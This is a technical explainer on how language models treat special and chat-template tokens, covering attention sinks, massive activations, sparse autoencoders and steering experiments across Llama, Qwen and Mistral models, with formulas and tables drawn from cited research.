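# Special tokens in language models: what their activations encode and what editing them shows

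## Special tokens, attention sinks and sparse autoencoders explained

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered entries in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokens stand for words or pieces of words, but special tokens mark structure, such as the start of the sequence or the end of a speaker's turn. *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, similarly distinguishes regular tokens, which represent text in human languages, from control tokens, which represent a specific function. People who use a chatbot rarely see special tokens, because the software around the model adds them to the input and removes them from the output.

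These markers might only separate one turn from the next, or they might also hold information about the conversation that shapes the answer. The question matters because special tokens are often outliers inside a model. Some have massive activations, which are values in a few channels that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Some are attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about.

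### One question in two chat templates

A chat template is the fixed pattern of special tokens and role names that wraps each message. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the template for Llama 3. If the only input is a user's question about the capital of France, the sequence starts with a begin-of-text token, followed by a header made up of a header-opening token, the word "user", a header-closing token and an empty line. Then come the question and an end-of-turn token. The prompt ends with a second header, which has the word "assistant" in place of "user". The model then generates its answer, followed by an end-of-turn token.

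Qwen2.5 uses only two markers. One opens the turn and comes directly before the role name, and the other closes the turn after the message. A newline separates the role name from the message. If the developer provides no system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the template inserts a default one. The configuration file in Hugging Face's *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* contains the default text, which introduces the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. Qwen2.5 therefore receives a system turn before the question about France.

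| Job | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the start of the sequence | Begin-of-text token | No dedicated token |
| Open a turn | Header-opening token | Turn-opening token |
| Name the speaker | An ordinary word such as "user" | An ordinary word such as "user" |
| Separate name from message | Header-closing token, empty line | Newline |
| Close a turn | End-of-turn token | Turn-closing token, newline |
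| Token at position 0 | Begin-of-text token | Turn-opening token |

Role names such as "user" and "assistant" are ordinary vocabulary, but Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, count them as special tokens because they help structure the text alongside the markers. "Template token" is a safer name for the wider group of markers and role names. "Delimiter" covers anything that separates stretches of text, including full stops and newlines.

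Qwen lists no beginning-of-sequence token for its models and warns developers against giving that role to the turn-opening token, since the first turn could then open with two of them during fine-tuning. A Qwen2.5 chat therefore has the turn-opening token at position 0 and again at the start of every later turn. A researcher can compare the same token in both places to separate the effect of its identity from the effect of its position. Ordinary Llama 3 prompts don't allow this comparison, because the begin-of-text token occurs only once, at position 0.

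### The residual stream, RMSNorm and attention

Inside the model, each token position has a vector of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token alone, and every layer adds to it in two steps:

$$h_t = x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x))_t, \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = h_t + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t))$$

Attention moves information between positions. The MLP, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at position $t$ into probabilities for the token at position $t+1$.

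RMSNorm rescales a vector before each step. For a vector $x$ with $d$ channels, learned gains $g_i$ and a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero, it computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2+\varepsilon}}$$

The denominator is the same for every channel, so one huge value shrinks all the others. If one of 4,096 channels is 1,000 and the rest are 1, the denominator is about 15.7. Before the gains are applied, the large channel becomes about 64 and each of the others about 0.06. A vector with a massive activation therefore gives the next layer much the same input whatever its remaining channels contain.

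An attention head computes a query vector $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from the normalised vector at each position. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the resulting output, are

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors. The fraction is the softmax function. Its outputs sum to one, and, as Li and colleagues note, every position that the head can reach gets a weight above zero. A head with nothing useful to fetch still has to spend its full budget of attention. It can come close to doing nothing if most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is small, which is one reason a sink might be useful.

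The sum runs only over $l\le i$ because a position cannot attend to later tokens. At position 0 there is a single term with a weight of exactly 1, so the vector there depends only on that token at every layer. Llama 3's begin-of-text token has the same activations before a question about France as before a request for a poem, so it cannot hold information about the conversation. It can still affect the answer, because every later position can attend to it.

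The same reasoning applies to any part of the prompt that never varies. In Qwen2.5, that includes the whole default system turn. In Llama 3, it includes the first header, as long as the user speaks first. However, developers who copy the example in Meta's *Llama 3.1* put the current date into a system turn, and the vectors from the date onwards can differ from day to day. After the question, the end-of-turn token's activations can encode information from every word the user wrote, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from the last token of the assistant header. "Only punctuation" is therefore a much more plausible description of special tokens at the start of a prompt than at the end.

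### Sparse autoencoders

A single residual vector mixes many properties, and most of its individual channels are hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), Anthropic's study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, starts from the hypotheses that a model represents a concept as a direction in the vector space and that it fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network for finding such directions. Researchers train it on vectors collected from the language model, whose own weights stay fixed.

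The SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

The encoder turns the vector $x$ into a much longer code $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up directions $d_k$, each scaled by $z_k$. These directions form a dictionary, and each entry, with its direction and strength, is called a latent. A feature is the property of the text, or of the coming output, that researchers take the latent to represent, though many papers use "feature" for both the latent and the property. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the dictionary as overcomplete because it has more entries than the vector has channels. The SAE of Li and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 latents, eight per channel. Templeton and colleagues used up to about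 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token.

In the standard version $f$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

The squared term measures reconstruction error, and the penalty keeps the code sparse. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each $z_k$ in the penalty by the length of $d_k$. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making the strengths small and the directions long, without changing the output.

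This penalty has a side effect. Suppose one latent of unit length should have strength $s$. Minimising $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=s-\lambda/2$, so the SAE reports a weaker activation than the true one. Shu and colleagues call this shrinkage bias. The JumpReLU version avoids it with a learned threshold $\theta$:

$$f(u)=\begin{cases}u & u>\theta\\ 0 & u\le\theta\end{cases}, \qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_0$$

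Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 gives 0 and an input of 2 gives 2. An active latent costs the same whether its strength is 2 or 20, so the penalty no longer pulls strong activations down. (A crosscoder extends the idea to one dictionary for two models, which allows a comparison between a base model and its chat version.)

Neither version captures everything. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues may leave up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The choice of training text also matters for special tokens, because an SAE trained on few chat markers is a poor tool for studying them. Li and colleagues compared three ways of training a ReLU SAE on layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The base-2 logarithm of the squared error at special tokens was 5.20 with ordinary documents, 1.51 with chat data cut into blocks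 of 2,048 tokens, and 0.65 with their proposed method, which feeds in each conversation separately. Switching to chat data therefore reduced the error itself about thirteenfold, and the proposed method cut the remaining error by slightly less than half.

### Three tests of a claim about a feature

Labeling a latent is much easier than showing that the label is right. There are three ways to test whether a latent represents a given feature.

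To pass the pattern test, a latent has to fire on something a person can describe. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity. They took roughly 1,000 activations for each of four latents and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the proposed description. The text matched well when the activation was strong and less well when it was weak. They found it harder to measure whether a latent fires every time its concept appears.

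The prediction test is stricter. The latent's strength should predict something that the token itself does not reveal, such as the topic of the question or whether the model is about to refuse, and it should do so on examples not used to choose the label. This test is essential for special tokens. Imagine a latent that fires on every header-opening token and nowhere else. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o score latents from 1 to 5 on their five strongest contexts, with 5 for a clear pattern and no exceptions. This latent would score 5, but it would only indicate that a header is opening, which is already visible in the prompt.

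In the behaviour test, researchers change the latent and check that the output changes in the way the label implies. The match matters because almost any large enough change to the residual stream will damage the text, and damage alone doesn't support any particular label. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum natural value, and the model then described itself as the bridge. Their latent for errors in code is stronger evidence because it worked in both directions. When they raised it on correct code, the model produced an error message, and when they pushed it well below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

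### Editing at a special token and editing with its feature

Steering is the usual form of the behaviour test. Researchers add a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ to the residual stream while the model generates text:

$$x'_t=x_t+\alpha\,m_t\,v$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 at edited positions and 0 elsewhere. With an SAE, $v$ is usually a decoder direction $d_k$. Holding latent $k$ at a chosen value $c$ means adding $(c-z_k)d_k$.

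Li and colleagues write their steering step as $z'=z+\alpha d_k$, which cannot be right, because $z$ has one entry per latent and $d_k$ has one per channel. The natural fix is to add $\alpha$ to entry $k$ of $z$ and then decode, which gives $\hat{x}+\alpha d_k$. If this replaces the original vector, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The fair baseline is then a run with the SAE in place and $\alpha=0$, which they include.

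The mask and the direction are separate choices, and the phrase "intervening on special tokens" can refer to either. An edit at a special token is a restriction on the mask:

An experimenter can replace the vector at the end-of-turn token after the France question with that token's average vector over many other prompts. They leave every other position alone and check whether the model still answers "Paris".

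An edit with a special token's feature is a restriction on the direction:

An experimenter can find the sparse autoencoder latent that fires most strongly on the turn-opening token, then add its direction to the model's activations at every position while the model writes its answer.

If the France answer changes in the upper example, it depended on something at that position, provided the average vector is not so unusual that it disrupts the model by itself. A change in the lower example shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the turn-opening token normally influences the answer through it, since the edit also applies the direction to content words, where it may never occur. The lower edit is also applied more often, because an edit at one prompt token happens once, whereas an edit at every position is repeated for each new token, or 200 times in a 200-token answer.

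Li and colleagues' abstract describes their experiment as intervening on special token activations. They chose each latent by how strongly it fired on a special token and then steered with it, but their formula has no term for position. This suggests that they made edits using a special token's feature, rather than specifically editing the activations at that token.

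## Measurements of activation size and attention at special tokens

Researchers identified attention sinks while trying to save memory. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with every new token. One way to limit the cache is to keep only those of the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the last 1,020.

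When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with newlines, perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the model needed something at the start of the sequence but not those particular words. Attention maps of Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 short sentences, suggested why. Tokens attended mostly to their neighbours in the first two layers and heavily to the first token from the third layer on. Dropping that token from the cache removes a large part of the softmax denominator, which sharply changes the weights on all the remaining tokens. The researchers named such tokens attention sinks.

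One initial token gave most of the reduction in perplexity, but four reduced it further. For Llama-2-7B on a longer text, perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that one token was not enough because of how the training data was prepared. Llama 2's developers put a beginning-of-sequence token before each paragraph and then cut the text into chunks, so position 0 usually held an arbitrary token.

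### The size and location of massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an activation as massive if its value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values at one layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four were massive. The massive values always fell in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

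The large values appeared abruptly in the output of layer 2, stayed almost constant until layer 30 and then shrank. On a multiple-choice prompt, LLaMA2-7B began at layer 3 to concentrate most of its attention on the two tokens with massive activations. This agrees with the earlier attention maps and shows that a sink can also form at a delimiter later in the text.

The largest activations hardly depended on what the text was about. Over 100 sequences, the activation largest in magnitude averaged 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and −1,278 in LLaMA2-13B, with a standard deviation of 15. An activation that is nearly the same for every text carries little information about any particular text, but the model can still depend on it, as the deletion experiments in a later section show.

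Models differ in which tokens have massive activations:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models tested by Sun, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters and some words such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same rise, plateau and fall over depth in newer Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP in layer 7 adds the large values and the MLPs in layers 35 and 36 cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge within a single layer, and that the direction of the vector remains stable after that layer.

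Sinks are less regular in some recent architectures. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) compared eight models. In Llama 3.1-8B, sinks were present at the first layer measured. In GPT-OSS-20B, a layer's type of attention determines whether it can attend to position 0. In Qwen3.6-27B, sink-like states can appear, disappear and reappear. A measurement at one middle layer is therefore a reasonable summary of Llama 2 but could be misleading for Qwen3.6.

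### Position or token identity

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary at position 0 to test whether massive activations depend on a token's position or its identity. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.40% and 99.93% of tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did at later positions. In Llama 3 8B, only 300 of the 128,256 tokens did not develop them at position 0. These were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values.

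In these models, then, a begin-of-text token has massive activations because it comes first, and almost any word in its place would have them too. The size of the activations cannot be evidence that the model has stored something about the token's meaning. Nor does the rest of the text have to make sense. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens with no beginning-of-sequence token. In one sequence, the first token was the Czech word "stejně", and it was the only one of the five with massive activations. (Why a model's weights single out the first position is the subject of the next section.)

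Mistral-7B is an exception. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, ran one example text through it with the beginning-of-sequence token in different places and recorded the activations after layer 16 and the attention in layer 17:

| Place of the beginning-of-sequence token | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|
| Absent | First full stop |
| At the start | Beginning-of-sequence token |
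| After the first full stop | Both |

Without its beginning-of-sequence token, Mistral-7B had no massive activations at position 0. The token also produced them in the middle and at the end of the text, so its identity matters in this model. Oh and colleagues found that Llama 2, by contrast, responds to the starting position but not to this token. The result in the third row is partly expected, since a token cannot affect a full stop that comes before it.

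This conflicts with the first table, which lists Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at the first token. The two results would agree if the sequences used for the table started with a beginning-of-sequence token. Oh and colleagues' evidence comes from a single text, but it shows that a researcher who leaves out this token may be studying a different sink from the one present in normal use.

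### Large activations, attention and importance

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, devised a score that allows comparisons between models. For each attention head, they average the weight that position $k$ receives from itself and all later positions:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=k}^{T-1}a_{ik}$$

Here $T$ is the sequence length, set to 64 tokens. A head has a first-token sink if its $\alpha_0$ is above 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly would have an $\alpha_0$ of about 0.07. The model's score is the percentage of its heads that have a first-token sink. LLaMA3-8B scored 99% on natural text and 91% on random tokens.

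Massive activations don't guarantee an attention sink. When Gu and colleagues repeated one token 64 times, LLaMA3-8B's attention-sink score fell to zero, even though the massive activations remained. Every position held the same token and could attend only to copies of it, so every position developed the same vector as the first, including the massive activations, and attention no longer concentrated on one position.

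Sinks can also form without the largest activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that replace much of their softmax attention with linear attention. In these models, sink tokens ranked lower by activation size than in a model with full attention, and their ranks varied more from layer to layer. Qwen3-8B may be a milder case, in which attention sometimes shifts before activation size jumps. *Before Attention Sinks Form* places the start of its sinks mainly near layer 3 or layer 7, while the jump in size comes at layer 7.

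Attention is also a poor measure of how much information a head takes from a token, because value vectors differ in length. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token has a far longer residual vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10% to a word whose value vector has length 1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the word contributes one of length 0.1.

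Some methods for shrinking the cache, such as H2O and SnapKV, keep the tokens that have received the most attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that this assumes attention tracks causal importance. A sink may matter a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another, and measuring attention alone can't show which. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), disrupting attention to the first token reduced performance across the whole sequence in free recall, where a model reproduces a list in any order. The same disruption had no significant effect in a running-span task, which tests memory for the most recent items.

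### Turn markers in chat-formatted text

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, mostly leaves the first-token sink in place. On Gu and colleagues' score, LLaMA2-7B went from 92.47% to 92.88% and LLaMA3-8B from 99.02% to 98.85%, while Mistral-7B dropped more, from 97.49% to 88.34%. Mistral's high base score also suggests that the test sequences started with a beginning-of-sequence token, given what Oh and colleagues found without one. This score covers only the first token, so it would miss a sink at a turn marker in the middle of a conversation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use a broader version that takes the largest $\alpha_k$ in the first half of the sequence, which can detect a sink at a later token but doesn't identify the token.

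In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on long solutions to competition mathematics problems. The beginning-of-sequence token and the next two tokens, which belong to the chat template, were attention sinks. All three became sinks at the same early layer and remained so for the same number of layers. They come before the user's question, so their activations cannot contain any information about it.

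Template tokens near the start are sinks in only some models. In 500 of these solutions, Wong and colleagues counted 1,500 early sinks in the DeepSeek model, or three per solution. A smaller run of 30 gave two per solution. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had one per solution on the same 500. The DeepSeek model wrote all the solutions, so the difference may come from the template each model was trained on.

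Other sinks, which Wong and colleagues call secondary sinks, formed much later in the text, at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 in one example. These tokens looked ordinary until layer 22, where an MLP turned their vectors towards the vector at position 0. They drew less attention than the first token and lasted for 2 to 22 layers. In Qwen3-14B, about a fifth of secondary sinks were newlines and about a third were the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9.

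The number of vectors that point in almost the same direction as the one at position 0 (a cosine similarity above 0.95) depends heavily on the model. In the run of 30 solutions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had none, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had about three per solution, Qwen3-14B had about 255 per solution and Qwen3-32B had more than 1,100 per solution. Instruction tuning made little difference in Qwen2.5-14B, which had a total of 87 before and 94 after. Training on mathematics seems to matter far more, since Qwen2-7B had 7 and Qwen2-Math-7B had 68,709. These counts do not measure the attention each token received.

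A mathematics solution is one long answer with few if any turn markers after the opening, so these results don't show whether markers in the middle of a conversation become sinks. The vocabulary test suggests that Qwen2.5's turn-opening token has massive activations at position 0 and usually lacks them when it opens later turns. But the finding that tokens "rarely" have them at later positions describes the vocabulary as a whole, and delimiters are the known exceptions. If Qwen3-32B receives the same format as Qwen2.5, some of the template's newlines could also be among its many secondary sinks.

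More direct evidence comes from image generation. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined image generators that use a language model to encode the prompt, and identified chat-template tokens as the dominant attention sinks. It also concludes that these tokens help convey the prompt's meaning to the image. This is a reason not to dismiss template tokens as empty, but these image generators are too different from chat models for the result to establish what happens between turns.

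A researcher could settle this by recording $\alpha_k$ and the activation sizes at every template token in a long conversation, at every layer. The measurements would also help show how much an end-of-turn token can pass on. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ before the jump in size but have almost identical directions after it. If an end-of-turn token underwent the same change, it could pass on very little about the user's message.

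## How weights turn first tokens and delimiters into attention sinks

The way massive activations form affects how much an end-of-turn token can pass on about the user's message. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this process through the weights of Llama and Qwen models, mainly Llama 2 7B. The first token can attend only to itself, which turns its vector towards a particular direction. An early MLP converts vectors near that direction into huge values in a few channels. These values stay in the residual stream until a late block cancels them, and while present they make the token's keys almost the same for every text. The researchers call these tokens spike tokens and the channels spike channels.

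### Attention at the first position

At position 0, each head gives a weight of 1 to the token itself and outputs that token's value vector. Let $\tilde x_0$ be the normalised vector, $W_V^{(h)}$ the matrix that computes the value in head $h$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ the matrix that writes the head's output back to the residual stream. Then

$$\mathrm{Attn}(\tilde x)_0=\sum_h W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\tilde x_0=M\tilde x_0$$

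The matrix $M$ contains only trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. It turns almost any token's vector towards the direction that triggers the MLP, so nearly every token in the vocabulary develops massive activations at position 0. At later positions, a head usually mixes the values of several tokens, and the mixture points in a different direction.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested this by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it. That token became a new sink in both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, so what matters is self-attention rather than the position number. In a second experiment, they left the mask alone and changed the attention output $o$ at index 10 to

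$$o'=\mu+\lambda(o-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average value vector. Raising $\lambda$ also created a sink, whereas multiplying the whole of $o$ by the same factor did not.

Li, Jiang and colleagues explain both results by variance. Averaging value vectors makes the output vary less from text to text, and this averaging happens at every position except the first. But an MLP processes one vector at a time, so it cannot detect variance across texts. A fixed begin-of-text token is also a strong sink despite having zero variance at position 0. They used random tokens for their measurements because of this zero variance. More plausibly, the MLP responds to how far a vector lies from the average, and in which direction. This is compatible with the fixed map, since a token that can attend only to itself also passes through $M$.

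Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, focus on the length of the attention output. They assume that value vectors have length 1 and share a common direction, with which each has a cosine similarity of $\alpha$. If a head gives weight $p_j$ to token $j$, the expected squared length of its output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o\|^2=\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

The squared length is 1 at position 0. With $\alpha=0.6$ and equal attention to ten tokens, it is 0.424, so the length is about 0.65. In Llama 3.1 8B without a begin-of-text token, the measured length in the first layer fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64.

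Length can't be the only signal, because it was still 0.82 at position 1. The formula also creates a problem for Peng and colleagues' claim that the first token's output has the more consistent direction. Averaging cancels the differences between value vectors and leaves their common direction, so in the example the cosine similarity with that direction rises from 0.6 to about 0.92. Something in the trained weights must distinguish the first token by direction. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon* (2025) gives direct evidence of this in Llama 2. It found that the first attention layer already separates first tokens from later ones, and that neuron 912 in the first MLP distinguishes them perfectly on its own.

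Sequences of one repeated token provide a further check, because every token in them develops the same vector as the first. When the 2025 study switched off the neurons that give Llama 2's first token its large norm, the norm of repeated tokens fell too. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) confirms in five models that these sequences have no first-token sink. Including one different token raised the sink score from 0 to between 0.68 and 0.80 in Llama 2 7B and between 0.42 and 0.55 in Qwen2-7B, but the score stayed near 0 in Pythia-1B.

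Mistral-7B is again an exception. When Peng and colleagues removed its beginning-of-sequence token, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 87.45% to 1.87%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the token affected only the first two layers. From the third layer on, the share was 95.39% with the token and 95.35% without it.

### The quadratic amplifier

The MLP in these models computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(u)=\frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

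where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For large positive inputs, SiLU changes almost nothing. It turns 10 into 9.9995, for example. Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through Llama 2 7B and found that SiLU left both the direction and the length of its input nearly unchanged at spike tokens.

If SiLU does nothing, each hidden neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the same input. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $c_{ki}$ be the weight from neuron $i$ to output channel $k$. The output in channel $k$ is then a quadratic function of the input:

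$$y_k\approx\sum_i c_{ki}(a_i\cdot\tilde x)(b_i\cdot\tilde x)=\tilde x^{\top}S_k\tilde x$$

Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. In a spike channel, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this matrix is far larger than the rest. Its unit eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same for all spike channels, so

$$y_k\approx\lambda_k(s\cdot\tilde x)^2$$

Once the RMSNorm gains are absorbed into the weight matrices, $\tilde x$ has length $\sqrt d$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde x$ and $s$, then $s\cdot\tilde x=\sqrt d\cos\theta$ and

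$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

The paper prints the last step as $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which leaves out the square on $\sqrt d\cos\theta$. With the square and $d=4{,}096$, a cosine of 0.05 multiplies the eigenvalue by about 10, and a cosine of 0.5 multiplies it by 1,024, compared with 32 without the square. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/4{,}096$, which gives a factor of 1. Massive activations can therefore appear within a single MLP, and only at the few tokens that are well aligned with $s$.

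The formula also predicts that the ratio between two spike channels is the same at every token, because $d\cos^2\theta$ cancels and leaves the ratio of the eigenvalues. The four massive values in Llama 2 7B from the previous section occur at two tokens in the same two channels. If the two larger values belong to the same token, the ratios nearly match, as predicted, at 2,622/1,547 = 1.69 for that token and 802/477 = 1.68 for the other.

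However, the approximation holds only when $\tilde x$ points one way along the direction. Reversing $\tilde x$ leaves $\cos^2\theta$ unchanged, but SiLU turns −10 into about −0.0005, so the real MLP would output almost nothing. Mao and colleagues also note that the quadratic account assumes near-identity behaviour.

A very small number of neurons are mostly responsible for turning these tokens into attention sinks. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that neuron 7890 in the second MLP of Llama 2 7B has exceptionally large input weights and responds strongly to the first token but hardly at all to later ones. Its output weights are near zero except in a few channels, including 2533, one of the two channels with massive activations.

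Oh and colleagues tested how much Llama 3 8B depends on such neurons. They set the gate and up weights of five neurons in one MLP to zero, which is 40,960 weights or about 0.0005% of the model. Average perplexity on three text collections rose from 8.22 to 122.74. When they instead zeroed the weights of all the other neurons in that MLP, perplexity rose only to 20.95. Zeroing five neurons in the same way raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 405B from 3.61 to 1,135. These results show that the models depend on the neurons, but they don't separate the effect at the first token from the effect at delimiters.

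Massive activations do not require a gate. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes similar spikes in the ungated MLPs of a small GPT model and presents them as evidence that the cause is not specific to SwiGLU, the gated design above. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached the same conclusion by retraining models with other designs, as the next section describes. An ungated MLP with one dominant neuron would give an output roughly proportional to $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, so it could still amplify one direction, but less selectively.

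### From the step-up block to the step-down block

Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and the MLP as separate blocks. A step-up block adds the massive activations and a step-down block cancels them:

| Model | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | MLP in layer 2 | MLP in layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 28 layers | MLPs in layers 4 and 5 | MLP in layer 27, attention in layer 28 |
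| Qwen2.5 14B, 48 layers | MLP in layer 5 | MLPs in layers 45 to 47, attention in layer 48 |
| Qwen3 14B, 40 layers | MLP in layer 7 | Attention in layer 40 |

The values that the blocks in between add to the spike channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so the massive activations persist until a block adds values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* links the sudden appearance of massive activations to the normalisation and weights of one layer. Qwen2.5 7B doesn't quite fit this description because it has two step-up blocks.

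In Llama 2 7B, the step-down MLP has the same kind of amplifier as the step-up MLP. Its normalised input preserves the vector's direction but almost no information about its size, so the MLP can reliably cancel the massive activations only if they are about the same size in every text. This fits the earlier finding that the model's largest activation barely changes between texts.

The secondary sinks described earlier also form in an MLP, but much deeper in the network. Wong and colleagues found that the length of this MLP's output vector determines how much attention the token draws and for how many layers. A longer vector should persist through more layers, because later layers must add more to change its direction.

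### Full stops and newlines

A full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so it doesn't pass through $M$ automatically. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that it comes close to doing so by attending mostly to itself. Delimiter embeddings are almost parallel to the vector of RMSNorm gains, so their largest channels receive the largest gains and the embeddings are unusually long after normalisation.

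A longer vector produces both a longer query and a longer key. Suppose a token scores 2 with itself and 0 with each of ten earlier tokens. After the softmax, it gives 42% of its attention to itself. If its normalised vector doubles in length, its query and key double too, so its score with itself rises to 8 and its attention to itself rises to 99.7%. Its attention output is then close to what it would be at position 0. If this happens in enough heads, the fixed map turns the token towards $s$ and the MLP amplifies it.

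This explanation does not account for why only the first full stop or newline has massive activations in Llama 2 7B, since every full stop starts with the same embedding and so has the same length after the first normalisation. It also does not account for why the first full stop in Mistral-7B loses its massive activations if the text opens with a beginning-of-sequence token. Early heads may attend to that token instead of to the full stop itself, but Oh and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

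Training data may also affect which delimiters become sinks. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that Llama 3.1 8B, unlike Llama 2 7B, had no sink at the first delimiter in ordinary prose. The paper suggests that a token becomes a sink only if it has little meaning in almost all contexts. Punctuation carries meaning in code, and Llama 3.1's training data contained about 2.6 trillion tokens of code, compared with at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2. The two models differ in many other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

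Delimiters can also attract attention without massive activations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that boundary tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. Their median magnitude in the massive-activation channels was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content tokens. So a turn marker that receives extra attention has not necessarily gone through the amplifier.

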